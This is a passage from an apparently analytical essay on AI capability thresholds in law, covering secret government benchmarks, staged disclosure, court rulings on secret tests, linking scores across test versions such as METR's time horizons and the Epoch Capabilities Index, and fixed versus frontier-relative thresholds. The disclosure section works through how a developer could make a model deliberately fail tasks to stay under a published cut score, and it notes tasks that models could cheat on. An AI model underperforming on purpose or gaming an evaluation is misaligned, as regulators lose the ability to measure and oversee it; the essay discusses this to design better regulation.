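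Protect Democracy did not request the benchmark or its threshold, so the government hasn't had to defend keeping them secret. It would have a better case for withholding them than for withholding the framework. A hacking test written by an intelligence agency might contain working attacks on real software, or reveal which attacks the agency knows about. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them for later tests.

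The reasons for secrecy are strong for the tasks and answers but much weaker for the threshold. Publishing how capable an AI hacker has to be to meet the threshold would reveal what level of skill worries the government, but not how to attack anything. Developers might aim to stay just under the threshold, but in most areas of law that is acceptable, because a company that keeps its model below the level the legislature chose is complying. Officials have more reason to worry about publishing the cut score, since a developer could use it to hide a model's ability.

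### The comparison with export controls

De Mooy argues that the US government already knows how to publish a threshold while keeping the test secret. US export controls restrict the sale abroad of goods with military uses. For decades, officials have published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, but kept their assessment methods classified. An exporter can read the list and work out whether it needs a licence.

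This shows that publishing a threshold is compatible with national security, but not that it will be easy for AI. Many encryption products come under US controls if they use a symmetric key longer than 56 bits, and any engineer can look up the length of a key. A threshold based on an ability, such as "can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software without help", is just as easy to publish, but the developer has to run a test to find out whether its model has that ability. If the test is secret, the developer knows the rule but has to guess how it applies to its model. De Mooy suggests a public compute or capability screen so that developers know when to expect a review.

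Export controls are also a poor model for letting companies challenge a decision. De Mooy lists them among the fields that give companies a written explanation and an appeal. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that applies to other agencies' decisions.

The published list did not help Anthropic either when the government restricted its models in June. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Trump administration rescinded a rule in May 2025 that would have added model weights to the list, and Commerce is unlikely to have used a list category against Anthropic. The company therefore had no published AI threshold to check its models against, and according to Protect Democracy it had ninety minutes to comply.

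### What courts have decided about secret tests

No court seems to have ruled on a secret AI capability test. Judges have dealt with similar disputes over product standards, admission exams and job tests, and they have given more weight to secrecy when disclosure would damage the test.

The EU's Court of Justice came closest to endorsing the idea that a test is part of the rule in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). Two non-profits had asked the European Commission for four technical standards on toys and on nickel in coated objects. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the body that wrote them. The Court annulled the refusal. It reasoned that these "harmonised standards" are part of EU law, since a product that follows them is presumed legal, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. One of the standards is a test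 protocol that describes how to simulate wear on a coated object before measuring how much nickel it releases, and the Court treated it as law that citizens must be able to read.

If the EU wrote a capability test into a harmonised standard, a developer or a campaign group could rely on this judgment to ask for the protocol. It would be less useful for obtaining the tasks. Publishing them could spoil the test, because models can be trained on them. The Court didn't face that problem with a wear test, so it only had to weigh public access against commercial interests. The EU's law on access to documents lets an overriding public interest defeat a commercial objection, but not an objection that disclosure would harm public security. The Commission could use that exception to withhold tasks on biological weapons.

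Admission tests become less useful once people have seen the questions, and New York has been in court several times over whether test makers must disclose them. A 1979 state law required test makers to release questions and answers after students had received their scores. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the medical school entrance exam and reused its questions, sued, arguing that federal copyright law protected them from compulsory publication. A district court agreed, but in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991) the federal appeals court overturned that judgment because the parties still disputed important facts, including how much disclosure would harm the test. In a separate case, *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki* (1995), a district judge temporarily blocked parts of the law after finding that the test makers would probably win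 their copyright claim.

The copyright argument would be of little use to the US government, which can't hold copyright in its own employees' work. It might matter if a regulator used tasks from outside contributors, as NIST's new testing programme does. The factual dispute is much more relevant to AI tests. Students wanted to check the marking, test makers wanted to reuse good questions, and the answer depended partly on how much new questions cost to write. For many years the College Board, which runs the SAT, released some versions of the exam and withheld others, and an AI regulator could do the same.

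*Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1979, shows one way to contest a test that is still in use. An electricity company used aptitude tests to fill six skilled jobs at a power plant. It rejected all ten applicants from the plant's union because none reached an acceptable score. The union filed a grievance and asked for the test questions, the answer sheets and the scores with names attached. The company handed over studies of whether the tests predicted job performance, and offered to show the questions to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union.

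The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for labour disputes, ordered the company to give the questions directly to the union, which had to promise not to copy them or show them to employees. The Supreme Court held that this didn't protect the test well enough. It doubted that anyone could punish the union for breaking the restrictions, and the order did little to prevent accidental leaks. The Court also ruled that the company could require an employee's consent before revealing their scores.

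The dispute that reached the Supreme Court was about who should receive the questions, and the company had been willing to let an expert see them. The case therefore doesn't establish that a test maker may keep a test from everyone. The reasons for using an expert are stronger for AI tests, because a union official might let a question slip to a colleague, but a developer could train its next model on the tasks.

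### Review by a cleared third party

When a developer contests a determination, a regulator could apply the *Detroit Edison* compromise by letting a security-cleared expert examine the tasks, answers and transcripts on the developer's behalf. The expert would report whether the tasks match the published ability, whether the answer key is right and whether the evaluators followed the protocol, without describing the tasks. The expert could find serious mistakes, like the broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro after recommending it.

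The Federation of American Scientists' article proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors for the US benchmark. These laboratories do research for a government sponsor and already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

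That makes these centres independent of the developers, but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already funds many of them. They would probably be good at finding broken tasks but less willing to report that the NSA had put the threshold in the wrong place. In *Detroit Edison*, the company offered to let the union pick the psychologist. A developer could similarly choose from a list of cleared experts, including some whose laboratories don't work for the agency that wrote the test. The law would need to set penalties for leaks, because the Supreme Court's main objection was that nobody could enforce the union's promise.

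Even a good reviewer can't replace public disclosure. Britain has used "special advocates", lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence against a person but usually can't discuss it with that person afterwards. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that this was unfair to detainees who had been told only general allegations, because they couldn't give their advocates useful instructions. A company facing a release rule has much less at stake than a detainee, but it has the same practical problem. A developer that knows only that its model has "advanced cyber capabilities" can tell a reviewer very little. If it knows that the model scored 52 against a cut score of 50, it can ask the reviewer to look for three tasks that the evaluators wrongly counted as solved.

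### A ladder of disclosure

A regulator can disclose a test in steps, starting with the parts whose release does the least damage, rather than publishing or hiding all of it.

| What the regulator discloses | What a challenger gains | What it costs the test |
|---|---|---|
| The ability tested and the threshold | Knows what the law requires, and can argue that the test measures something else | Almost nothing |
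| The cut score | Can see how close the result was and whether chance could explain it | A developer can aim just below it |
| The scoring rule | Can check the number of attempts, the tools and the way solves add up to a score | Little, as long as the code that checks each task stays secret |
| Sample tasks | Can judge whether the tasks suit the ability, and can practise the test | The regulator loses those tasks, and models can train on their style |
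| Retired tasks | Can look for errors in past determinations | The regulator needs a steady supply of new tasks |
| All current tasks, to a cleared reviewer | Can have a determination checked while it still matters | More people could leak the test, and the review takes time |

The first three steps are most useful together. Suppose the regulator in the invented three-hour law had mistakenly set the cut score on version 1 at 42 instead of 50. If it published only the cut score, nobody could tell. If it also published a scoring rule that included the formula and the number of tasks at each length, anyone could work out that 42 corresponds to a two-hour horizon and that the regulator was applying a stricter law than the legislature passed.

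Publishing the cut score helps a developer that wants to cheat. A model with a four-hour horizon should score about 56 on that test. To cut its chance of reaching the cut score of 50 to 4%, the developer would have to lower its expected score to about 42, which means making it fail about 14 tasks it could have solved. A developer that didn't know the cut score would have to hold the model back further to feel safe, and that would be easier to detect. But if the cut score were secret, an honest developer couldn't tell whether its model had exceeded it by two points or forty.

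Sample tasks are better for showing what a test is like than for predicting a result. With 20 samples spread evenly over the five task lengths, a model with a three-hour horizon would solve between 6 and 14 in about 97% of runs. A score of 6 is what to expect from a model with a horizon of about one hour, and 14 from one with a horizon of about eight hours. The samples would therefore show a developer which side of the threshold its model was on only if the model was well above or below it.

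Retired tasks allow a much more thorough check, but they come late. In the earlier example of a regulator that uses each of its 1,000 tasks three times, a task stays in use for about 15 months, which is too long for a developer whose release is on hold. The regulator might also have to keep some retired tasks secret permanently, such as those on making pathogens, and delay publishing hacking tasks until software makers have fixed the flaws in them.

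The regulator should publish the first five steps where it safely can, instead of showing them only to the developer. A developer will complain if a test wrongly covers its model but has no reason to complain if the test wrongly lets the model through. Only outsiders are likely to point out that second kind of error, and they can't do so if only the regulated companies can see the rule.

How many of these steps a regulator must take should depend on the duty the determination triggers. The first three are probably enough if it only requires a developer to notify an office. If it can keep a model off the market, the developer should also be able to send in a reviewer with a security clearance before the ban takes effect, or within days afterward if the danger is urgent. The US government could take the first step now, without declassifying any tasks, by publishing a sentence or two on what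 an AI model must be able to do to count as a covered frontier model.

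## Comparing scores across test versions

When a regulator replaces a leaked or saturated test, it must determine which score on the new version represents the same capability threshold as the old cut score. *Linking* statistically converts scores on one test version to the scale of another. Examination boards do this routinely, so that a candidate who sits a harder paper needs fewer marks to pass. AI evaluators have much less practice at linking, and AI models differ from exam candidates in ways that make some of the usual methods unreliable.

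### Equating and weaker conversions

*Equating* is the strictest form of linking. Once statisticians have equated two versions, a test-taker has no reason to prefer either, and a regulator can treat the converted scores as interchangeable. Specialists in educational testing usually require four conditions:

- Both versions measure the same ability.
- Both are equally reliable, meaning that chance moves scores about as much on one as on the other.
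- The conversion is symmetrical, so converting a score to the new scale and back gives the original score.
- The conversion is the same for every group of test-takers.

Reliability matters even if two versions of a test have the same average scores. In the invented three-hour law, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 8% chance of scoring below the cut score of 50 on 100 tasks through bad luck. If the regulator switched to 400 tasks of the same kinds and raised the cut score to 200, that chance would fall below 1%. A developer hoping to escape the duty would therefore prefer the shorter test, even though the longer one is better.

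Symmetry rules out ordinary regression. Regression pulls predictions towards the average, so the line that best predicts new scores from old ones differs from the line that best predicts old scores from new ones. A regulator's cut score would depend on which line it used.

A conversion that fails some of these conditions can still be useful. American universities compare applicants who took the SAT with those who took the ACT, an exam with different content, using published tables of roughly corresponding scores called concordances. These are good enough for comparing large numbers of students, but an individual student may do much better on one exam than the table predicts from the other. Using a concordance in law would lead to the same kind of error about individual models.

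### Item response theory and anchors

Most modern linking uses *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty. The number *a*, the task's discrimination, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. A task with high discrimination separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it, but gives little information about models far from that difficulty.

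The simple formula used for the three-hour law, *h*/(*h* + *t*), is the special case where *a* is 1, the model's ability is the natural logarithm of its horizon, and the task's difficulty is the natural logarithm of its human time. METR uses the same curve with a separate slope for each model. Unusually, human working time stands in for difficulty, so the result is in minutes instead of on an abstract scale.

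Version 2 of the invented test shows how linking works. It drops version 1's twenty 45-minute tasks, keeps the other 80 and adds twenty new ones. Suppose the regulator doesn't know how long the new tasks would take a person. It can still find the cut score:

1. It runs a range of models on version 2.
2. It estimates each model's ability from the 80 shared tasks, whose difficulty it already knows. A model with a three-hour horizon solves about 34 of them.
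3. It checks how often these models solve the new tasks. If three-hour models solve one in nine, the formula puts the difficulty of the new tasks at 24 hours.
4. It adds up a three-hour model's chances of success on all 100 tasks, which gives 36, the new cut score.

The shared tasks are called *anchors* because they tie the two scales together. A model can also be an anchor if evaluators run it on both versions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that an exam board can rarely get every candidate to answer every question, but an evaluator can run the same models on all the questions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that maintainers who revise a benchmark run common anchors under both versions, or else treat the two as separate tests.

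Different anchor models give slightly different conversions, and the resulting uncertainty is called *linking error*. If the conversions from *k* anchor models have a standard deviation of *s*, the linking error is about *s*/√*k*, so a regulator needs four times as many anchors to halve it. Running the disputed model more often doesn't reduce linking error, because the error shifts the cut score, which affects the result for every model near the threshold.

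### METR's change from Time Horizon 1 to 1.1

METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 is a good test of these ideas because METR published old and new values for some of the same models. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept. Of these, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long they take a person, and 13 got both. The other 102 stayed the same. METR removed or changed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat on them.

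At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, the software it had built to run its tests, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had a value on the old version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some very old ones would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR left out others because they were far from the frontier when they came out. Its announcement gives both the old and new values for seven models.

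| Model | Time Horizon 1, minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
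| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |

Estimated horizons rose for recent models and fell for older ones, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131.

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software. To test this, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270 and o3 from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, the horizons differed by at most three minutes. METR's explanation seems right for the average model, but Sonnet 4.5's 34% rise on unchanged tasks would have moved it past a cut score of 150 minutes.

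METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. It considers the new suite enough of an improvement to justify this change. That is a sensible choice for a research group, but a regulator has less freedom to change what a test measures, because the legislature wrote that quantity into the law.

### A cut score of 180 minutes

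Suppose a law had imposed a duty on models that reached a cut score of 180 minutes on Time Horizon 1. GPT-5 scored 138, so the duty would not have applied to it. If the regulator had then adopted version 1.1 and kept the same cut score, the duty would have applied, because the same model scored 214 on that version.

The regulator could try to prevent this by converting the cut score. The simplest way is to divide each anchor model's new value by its old one, average these ratios, and multiply 180 by the result. The average should be the geometric mean (the *k*th root of the product of *k* numbers), so that a doubling and a halving cancel out.

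The five recent models in METR's list have an average ratio of 1.23, which gives a new cut score of 221 minutes. GPT-5 is below it, as before. But GPT-5 is one of the five, and its large rise pulls the average up. If GPT-5 is left out of the average, the ratio is 1.16 and the cut score is 208 minutes, which GPT-5 exceeds. If the regulator uses all seven models, the two versions of GPT-4 pull the ratio down to 0.96. The cut score is then 173 minutes, and GPT-5 is again above it.

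A single ratio may also be the wrong way to convert scores between versions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) fits a straight line to the logarithms of seven models' horizons on the two versions. If one ratio worked for all models, the line would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would be expected to have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. A regression on the seven pairs in METR's announcement gives a slightly steeper line and a cut score of 241 minutes, or 226 without GPT-5.

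| Anchor models | Method | New cut score, minutes | GPT-5, at 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep the old number | 180 | Above |
| Five recent models | Average ratio | 221 | Below |
| Four recent models, without GPT-5 | Average ratio | 208 | Above |
| All seven models | Average ratio | 173 | Above |
| All seven models | Straight line | 241 | Below |
| Six models, without GPT-5 | Straight line | 226 | Below |

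A regulator has good reasons to reject some of these rows. It shouldn't use the disputed model as an anchor, because that partly assumes the answer. In the extreme case, a conversion curve that rises steadily and passes through GPT-5's two values turns 138 into 214 and the cut score of 180 into something higher, so GPT-5 would stay below the cut score however badly the two versions matched.

The GPT-4 models are a poor basis for an average ratio because their horizons are far from the cut score. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing a more flexible relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is only a little harder for a model than a three-minute one. In that range,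 a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. The November 2023 GPT-4's fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may therefore reflect only a small change in performance, and is a weak reason to move a three-hour cut score.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units. If so, averaging a halving at five minutes with a rise of a tenth at five hours makes little sense. This objection weakens claims about the speed of progress more than it weakens a legal threshold, which only requires the regulator to convert one point on the scale. But it is another reason to choose anchors close to that point.

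If the regulator leaves out GPT-5 and both GPT-4s, it gets 208 minutes, and GPT-5 is above that. If it leaves out only GPT-5 and uses a line to reduce the distortion from distant anchors, it gets 226 minutes, and GPT-5 is below that. Both choices are reasonable, so a regulator that chose after seeing the results could pick the answer it wanted. It should therefore commit to the anchors and the formula before it runs the new test.

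The linking error is too large to show whether GPT-5 falls above or below the converted cut score. If the five recent models used as anchors are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the cut score runs from about 184 to 266 minutes, and GPT-5's 214 is well inside it. A regulator would need roughly ten such anchors to estimate the cut score to within 10%, and about 35 to estimate it to within 5%.

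GPT-5's score is even less certain. Its published interval was 68 to 281 minutes on the old version and 117 to 480 minutes on the new one. Both intervals include 180 minutes, and the new interval includes every cut score in the table, from 173 to 241 minutes. The evidence was inconclusive on either version, so the choice of anchors determines the outcome only if the law requires a yes-or-no decision based on a single best estimate.

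### Whether a threshold in hours needs converting

One could object that the regulator shouldn't convert the cut score at all. A time horizon is appealing because human time gives it a meaning outside the test, so three hours should mean the same thing on any version. On this view, 138 and 214 minutes are two estimates of the same quantity. The regulator should keep the cut score at 180 minutes, use the better estimate and accept that its earlier result may have been wrong.

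This is persuasive if the new version is a larger or fairer sample of the work the law covers, but less so if the evaluators have changed how they measure human time. METR bases most of its task times on people who succeeded, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. A change like that would put many models above a three-hour threshold without making any of them more capable, so the regulator would have to convert the cut score to keep the legal standard the same. METR's January update did both, adding tasks and revising the human times of 26 old ones.

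Even the analysis code can change the result. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% although the tasks and the models' answers stayed the same. A 16% reduction would have taken GPT-5's horizon from 214 minutes to just under 180. A law's test protocol therefore has to include the formula that turns successes and failures into a score.

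### Changing the grader

Some tests use an AI model to grade answers that a program can't check. A new version of the grader then has the same effect as a new version of the test. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined a rule that flags any scientific paper an AI reviewer rates below 3. The rule would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5.

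Matching ranks instead of ratings removed much of the difference between the two versions of the grader. When each version selected its own top 30% of a second batch, they agreed on about 46 of 56 papers. When the selection used raw ratings, they agreed on 32, which is no better than chance. Exam boards use a similar method, called equipercentile linking, which treats two scores as equivalent if the same share of test-takers falls below each. Matching ranks works here because both versions graded the same papers. If the second version had received a stronger batch, the same percentile would have represented a higher standard.

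A regulator can detect a change of grader by keeping a fixed set of answers and regrading it at intervals. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, found that upgrading to a newer version from the same model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading 20 essays caught four of the five shifts in the study. Partway through, the researchers lost access to one grader because its provider restricted the old version. A regulator that relies on a commercial grader therefore needs a contract that keeps the same version available.

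### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to put many AI tests on one scale. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, combines 41 benchmarks in it, so that people can compare models over longer periods than any one benchmark lasts. The index uses item response theory but treats each benchmark as a single item. A model with capability *C* should score

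1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*.

The method doesn't require every model to be tested on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks serve as anchors for comparing the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder. A new model tested only on hard benchmarks can therefore still be placed on the scale.

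A benchmark's slope shows how wide a range of capability it can measure. In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty and saturates sooner.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale originally used the freezing and boiling points of water. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this scale in November 2026.

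The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues adopted this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it is not really true. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Converting scores between those two benchmarks would therefore overestimate one company's models and underestimate the other's.

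The same problem appears when people convert the index into hours. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts METR's horizons from their capability scores and explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5, the formula gives about 181 minutes, just over the invented cut score, but METR measured 138. For Claude Opus 4, it gives about 43 minutes, half of the 86 METR measured. A formula that fits the general trend well can still be off by a factor of two for the model in a legal dispute.

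Conversions are even less reliable when the tests measure different work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that people had extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that the forecasts are wrong, but it is at least as good a reason not to treat tidy benchmark tasks and messy office work as versions of the same test.

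A law could not simply require "an ECI of 160", because the values change. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the values of others, and it may also revisit the two fixed points. In 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better estimates of uncertainty as a reason. The switch is an improvement for researchers, but under a law it would be a refresh of the protocol.

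The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, November 2026) points out that the index depends on this choice. If a model's only result were a perfect score on ARC-AGI, the formula would give it a capability of about 178 if that score were counted as 99.9%, and about 167 if it were counted as 99%. The real effect is much smaller because each model has several scores, but it is greatest for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

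A regulator could deal with most of this by freezing one edition of the index, with its data, code and fixed points, and linking later editions to it. The frozen edition would still become outdated as its benchmarks saturated. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a scale for banks that avoids this by recalculating each benchmark's weight over a rolling 12 months, so that saturated benchmarks drop out. That method suits a bank choosing among current models, but in a law it would let the meaning of a cut score change without anyone deciding to change it. The composite score proposed for the EU's AI Act would also require a choice between a frozen edition and rolling weights.

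### Which conditions AI tests can meet

AI tests can easily meet the symmetry condition if the regulator chooses a suitable method, such as an average ratio. Regression does not meet it. On METR's seven pairs, the cut score is 241 minutes when the regression line predicts new values from old ones and 248 when it predicts old values from new ones. A line that matches the average and spread of both sets gives about 245 in either direction.

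Making sure that each version of a test measures the same ability takes planning. METR said it had updated its tasks without rigid selection criteria. A regulator could avoid that by publishing a blueprint that fixes the share of tasks of each type and length in every version. A good statistical fit between scores on two versions can't replace this planning. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and got a slope of 0.98 on one common scale for percentages and 1.98 on another, so whether the new test looks like a simple shift of the old one depends on which scale the analyst picks. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, more answer options and more reasoning, so neither result would make the two tests interchangeable.

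Formal equating requires both versions of a test to be equally reliable, but a regulator will often want the new one to be more precise. One purpose of METR's new suite was to measure strong models more precisely, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A regulator should not keep a new test as imprecise as the old one for the sake of formal equating. It should publish the chance of error on each version, because developers near the threshold will gain or lose from the difference.

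The hardest condition to meet is that the conversion should work for every group. Exam boards can check a conversion on thousands of candidates, but only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, and each trains its models differently. In METR's data, the three Claude models had an average ratio of 1.12, which would put the cut score at 201 minutes. The two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, had an average ratio of 1.41, which would put it at 254 minutes. Five noisy measurements can't show that the new suite favours OpenAI's models, but they give a regulator good reason to check. If the pattern held up, any single cut score would be unfair to at least one company, and separate cut scores for each company would be very hard to defend.

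Contaminated anchors make the law stricter than intended. Suppose leaked answers had raised the old values of two of the five recent models by 30%. Without the leak, the average ratio would have been higher and the converted cut score would have been about 245 minutes instead of 221, so the leak would bring some weaker models under the law. Leaked anchor tasks also lower the cut score, because models do too well on the shared tasks and the new tasks look harder than they are by comparison. Regulators use anchor tasks for longer than other tasks, so anchor tasks have the most chances to leak.

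Anchor models don't leak in this way, but companies withdraw them. METR ran an early version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks with the old software, because both models were due to be withdrawn before it finished moving to the new software. A regulator could require developers to keep a few old models available for testing. It could also store its own copies of open models. METR has measured several of these, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. However, open models usually lag some months behind the frontier, so they may not reach a high threshold when the regulator first needs them.

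Costa recommends that test makers choose a panel of anchor models in advance, from different families and spread across the whole range of scores. He estimates that a panel would need about 31 models to detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%, more than twice as many as METR re-measured. A regulator with one cut score could probably manage with fewer by choosing models just above and just below that score, from as many developers as possible.

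A regulator would have to repeat this conversion often. METR changed its tasks again less than ten months after Time Horizon 1.1, in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published their new measurements. A regulator that converted its cut score from the first version to the second and then to the third would carry the errors of both conversions. If those errors were independent and equal in size, the combined error would be about 1.4 times as large as either one. The regulator can instead convert directly from the first version each time if it runs some of the original anchor models on every new version, as long as the new tests can still measure models that old.

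## Fixed and moving thresholds, and who may change the test

Converting a cut score to a new test version makes sense only if the law is meant to require the same ability as before. Developers assume that it is when they ask a regulator not to change the standard. Some laws, however, are meant to require greater ability over time, and a regulator that kept the requirement fixed would be misapplying them.

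### Three kinds of change

In a *refresh*, the regulator replaces tasks or part of the protocol while the legal duty stays in force. When version 2 replaces version 1 in the invented three-hour law, the cut score falls from 50 to 36. A model needs the same three-hour horizon to reach either score, so the law is no stricter, though a developer who saw only the scores might think it was.

A legislature can also choose a new threshold. If it raised the threshold from three hours to six, the cut score on version 2 would be 50, the same as the cut score for three hours on version 1. The law would cover fewer models than before, even though its most visible number had not changed.

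A threshold can also move without anyone amending it. If a law covers every model with at least a quarter of the leading model's time horizon, the threshold rises whenever someone releases a model with a longer time horizon than the current leader's.

The EU's threshold moves in this way, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. It is hard to read this as meaning the models that were most advanced when the Act passed, because Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, likewise describes updates as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models.

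If the Commission chose a benchmark score to stand for high-impact capabilities and left it unchanged for three years, the score would still represent the frontier of the first year. The law would gradually extend to models that the definition excludes because they are far behind the leaders.

### One model over three years

Suppose a developer releases a model with a four-hour time horizon and never modifies it. The leading model at that point has a six-hour horizon, and the leading horizon then doubles every six months, which is slower than METR's recent estimates. One country applies the three-hour law. Its neighbour regulates models no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI this way. At this pace, a model a year behind has a quarter of the leading horizon.

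| Time since release | Leading model's horizon | Neighbour's threshold | Neighbour's cut score on version 1 | Is the four-hour model covered at home? | Is it covered next door? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 6 hours | 1.5 hours | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 year | 24 hours | 6 hours | 64 | Yes | No |
| 2 years | 96 hours | 24 hours | 85 | Yes | No |
| 3 years | 384 hours | 96 hours | 96 | Yes | No |

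The model should score about 56 on version 1 every year. The home jurisdiction keeps its cut score at 50, so the duty never ends. In the neighbouring jurisdiction, the model is no longer covered after about eight and a half months. If the neighbour had frozen its cut score at 36, in the third year it would still be regulating models with a horizon of an hour and a half, when the leading model's horizon was 256 times as long.

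A similar difference appears in forecasts based on training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would have passed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. For models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was stable at 14 to 16 new models a year. The first forecast is a running total and the second an annual count, so they aren't directly comparable, but the number of new models per year is forecast to grow only under the fixed threshold.

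### Choosing between them

A fixed threshold is the natural choice if a duty is meant to prevent a particular harm. A model that can help somebody build a weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better one. It may add less danger, though, once stronger models are widely available and defenders have used them to fix the flaws it could exploit. That argument is stronger for hacking, where a repaired flaw stays repaired, than for biological weapons.

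A frontier-relative threshold is better suited to duties meant to find unknown dangers, since these will probably appear first in the most capable models. It also keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady. But it can miss weaker models with a dangerous speciality. Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model below the frontier on general benchmarks might still help with cyberattacks. He recommends combining a capability trigger with benchmarks that test for specific harmful behaviour.

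A relative threshold is also harder for a developer to predict, because it depends on other companies' models, including unreleased ones. A definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, avoids much of this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* quotes it as covering a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Next year's threshold is then roughly the ability of the best model widely deployed today, so developers get a year's notice.

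The EU's definition includes no such notice, and it doesn't specify how close a model must come to the leading models to count as matching them. Somebody has to set that margin before a test can work.

### The Joint Research Centre proposal

The most detailed plan for doing so is Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, the study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that would combine existing benchmarks into one score. It works as follows:

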